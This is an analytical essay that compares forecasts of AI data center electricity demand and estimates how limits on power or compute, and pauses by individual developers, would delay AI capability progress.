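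IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers together will use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The agency's 2025 forecast, *Energy demand from AI*, was almost the same, at 945 TWh. The new projection accounts for shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, which make faster growth before 2030 less likely. Growth could exceed the projection after 2030, as investment relieves the shortages. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could power 15–27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. However, only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

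| Forecast | What it covers | Demand or supply | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | one run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | demand | 6 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | one run at a single campus | supply | 1–5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | one run across several US sites | supply | 2–45 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | largest run | demand | 4–16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | largest AI supercomputer | demand | 9 GW |
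| CSIS, longest scenario | all US generative AI | demand | 84 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | all data centers worldwide | expected use | 950 TWh |

The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Tripling the 2025 figure of 155 TWh gives 465 TWh, an average draw of 53 GW. That implies growth of 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with chip sales. If AI data centers have 50 GW of capacity at the end of 2026 and run at 71% of it, they will already be using electricity at a rate of about 310 TWh a year. They would then need to grow only 50% to reach the IEA's figure for 2030. The IEA's first projection matched total data center growth in 2025, but its figure for AI looks low unless construction slows sharply or many of the chips sold are not yet running.

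### How earlier forecasts have fared

One rough calculation from 2024 pointed to a shortage of power plants. If US data centers added an average of five million H100s a year from 2024 through 2026, and each needed 2 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, the chips would require 30 GW by the end of 2026. Gas plants take two to three years to build, so construction would have to start immediately, on a far larger scale than developers were planning.

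The estimate of demand has held up well. AI data centers worldwide probably have somewhat more than 50 GW of capacity, and if half to three quarters of that is in the United States, the American total is about 25–40 GW. The predicted shortage has only partly occurred. The calculation compared AI's power demand with average US generation, which is less than half of what the country's plants could produce, leaving plenty of spare power outside peak hours. Some developers also built their own gas plants. Still, PJM's latest capacity auction fell 6.8 GW short.

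Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States by 2030. That now looks too low, because the country has probably reached that level already or will reach it in 2027. But Epoch's assumption that a company could give 80% of its capacity to one training run looks too high. OpenAI's final training runs took about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If a company concentrated that 10% in a single 100-day run, the run would occupy 37% of its R&D capacity during that time. If inference used half of all its chips, the run would occupy less than a fifth of the total.

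Other forecasts from 2025 also underestimated growth:

- Pilz and colleagues' trend reached 1 GW and a million H100-equivalents in June 2027. Amazon's Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, by Cleanview's estimate, and xAI's Colossus 2 had more than a million H100-equivalents by November.
- EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and projected 60–140 GW for 2030. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 was 30 GW, partly because EPRI's starting figure was too low.
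- Bloomberg Intelligence, which EPRI cites, expected the largest cloud companies to spend $525 billion a year on AI data centers by 2032. IEA figures put the total capital spending of five technology companies on course for more than $700 billion in 2026.

One forecast of a slowdown has not yet come true. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a very large data center takes one to three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors would want to see returns from each step before paying for the next, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

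OpenAI's compute spending was then growing 2.2-fold a year. The company has since planned a threefold increase for 2026, so longer lead times have not yet slowed that growth. The article also gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI now expects by early 2028. But the argument is mostly about larger sums than anyone has spent, and it remains plausible for the end of the decade.

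These checks mostly concern data centers. Forecasts of training runs are harder for outsiders to check, because developers have disclosed little about their runs since Grok 4. Grok 4 was ahead of the pace needed to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. If training compute quadruples each year, that pace required a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶.

### If power per run stopped growing

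A simple calculation shows how much depends on power. Suppose no developer could ever give a single run more power than the largest one gets now. With run length also fixed, compute could grow only as fast as efficiency, or about 40% a year. The time needed for a hundredfold increase is:

years = log(100) / log(yearly growth factor)

At 1.4-fold a year this gives 13.7 years, compared with 3.1 years at 4.5-fold, a typical recent rate for training compute. Other changes could shorten the wait:

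| Assumption, with power per run capped except where noted | Years to 100 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Chip efficiency grows 40% a year, runs last 100 days | 13.7 |
| Chip efficiency grows only 26% a year | 19.9 |
| Runs lengthen to 200 days | 11.6 |
| Runs lengthen to 14 months | 9.4 |
| Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 11.6 |
| 14-month runs and 8-bit arithmetic | 7.3 |
| Power per run still grows 20% a year | 8.9 |

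Longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic each provide a one-time gain. A 14-month run is also the longest that makes sense given competition, and its results arrive almost a year later than those of a 100-day run. Some developers have already used 8-bit arithmetic for part of their training, so they have less to gain from it. Slow growth in power would add more over time than either change, because it compounds.

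A 100-day run on the whole of Colossus 2 could reach about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 59 times as much. If power stayed at Colossus 2's level, better chips alone would take about 12 years to close the gap. Adding 14-month runs and 8-bit arithmetic would shorten that to just under six years.

Better algorithms would help more. EPRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year. Combined with chips that improve 40% a year, that would make effective compute grow 4.2-fold a year, so it would rise a hundredfold in 3.2 years even with power capped. If algorithms improved only 1.7-fold a year, the low end of the range given earlier, the same rise would take 5.3 years.

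Even with the faster algorithms, the cap would slow the growth of effective compute, which would otherwise rise a hundredfold in 1.8 years. A limit that reduced experiments would also make algorithms improve more slowly.

### How slower compute growth would delay capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the progress of AI agents. It measures progress by "time horizon", a metric from the research group METR. An agent has a one-hour time horizon if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

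In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here k is a constant, and the growth rates are logarithmic. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of compute for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves that of time horizons.

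Whitfill and colleagues tested whether k is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each family used the same algorithms throughout. A single slope fitted the relation between compute and time horizon well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

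They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

The same equation can estimate the effect of a power limit. OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate as time horizons, about 3.3-fold a year. If that compute could grow only through efficiency gains of 40% a year, the doubling time for time horizons would rise from seven months to about 25. If the limit held back only the largest training run and experiments kept growing, algorithms would keep improving at the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise to only about 11 months. A limit on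 the size of one site would therefore slow progress much less than a limit on total power, since developers can run experiments at many smaller sites.

The main weakness of Whitfill and colleagues' model is its assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, progress could speed up even while compute grows slowly. In that case, the delays the model forecasts are probably too long.

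### One developer's delay and an industry-wide limit

Developers have recently held back large runs for reasons other than power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold while the company strengthened its safety measures. On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had postponed pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

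The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one run while continuing its research, and competitors can carry on as before. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale work continues and that Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

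A repeated delay has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each much stronger model to help build the next one. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds a similar delay for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

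An industry-wide limit on power, by contrast, would hold back every developer, so none could take over computing power that a rival had given up. If it limited total power, it would reduce experiments as well as final runs. It would also last, and its effects would compound. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, after one year developers would have 31% of the compute they would otherwise have had, and after three years they would have 3%.

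A power limit would not necessarily delay AI by years. The AI Futures Project's model gives a large role to AI systems that speed up AI research, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. A power limit could matter a great deal if that acceleration doesn't come soon, but if it does, much of the progress could happen before the limit's effects had time to compound.

A limit that affected only the United States would also change the competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose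 less capability than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.
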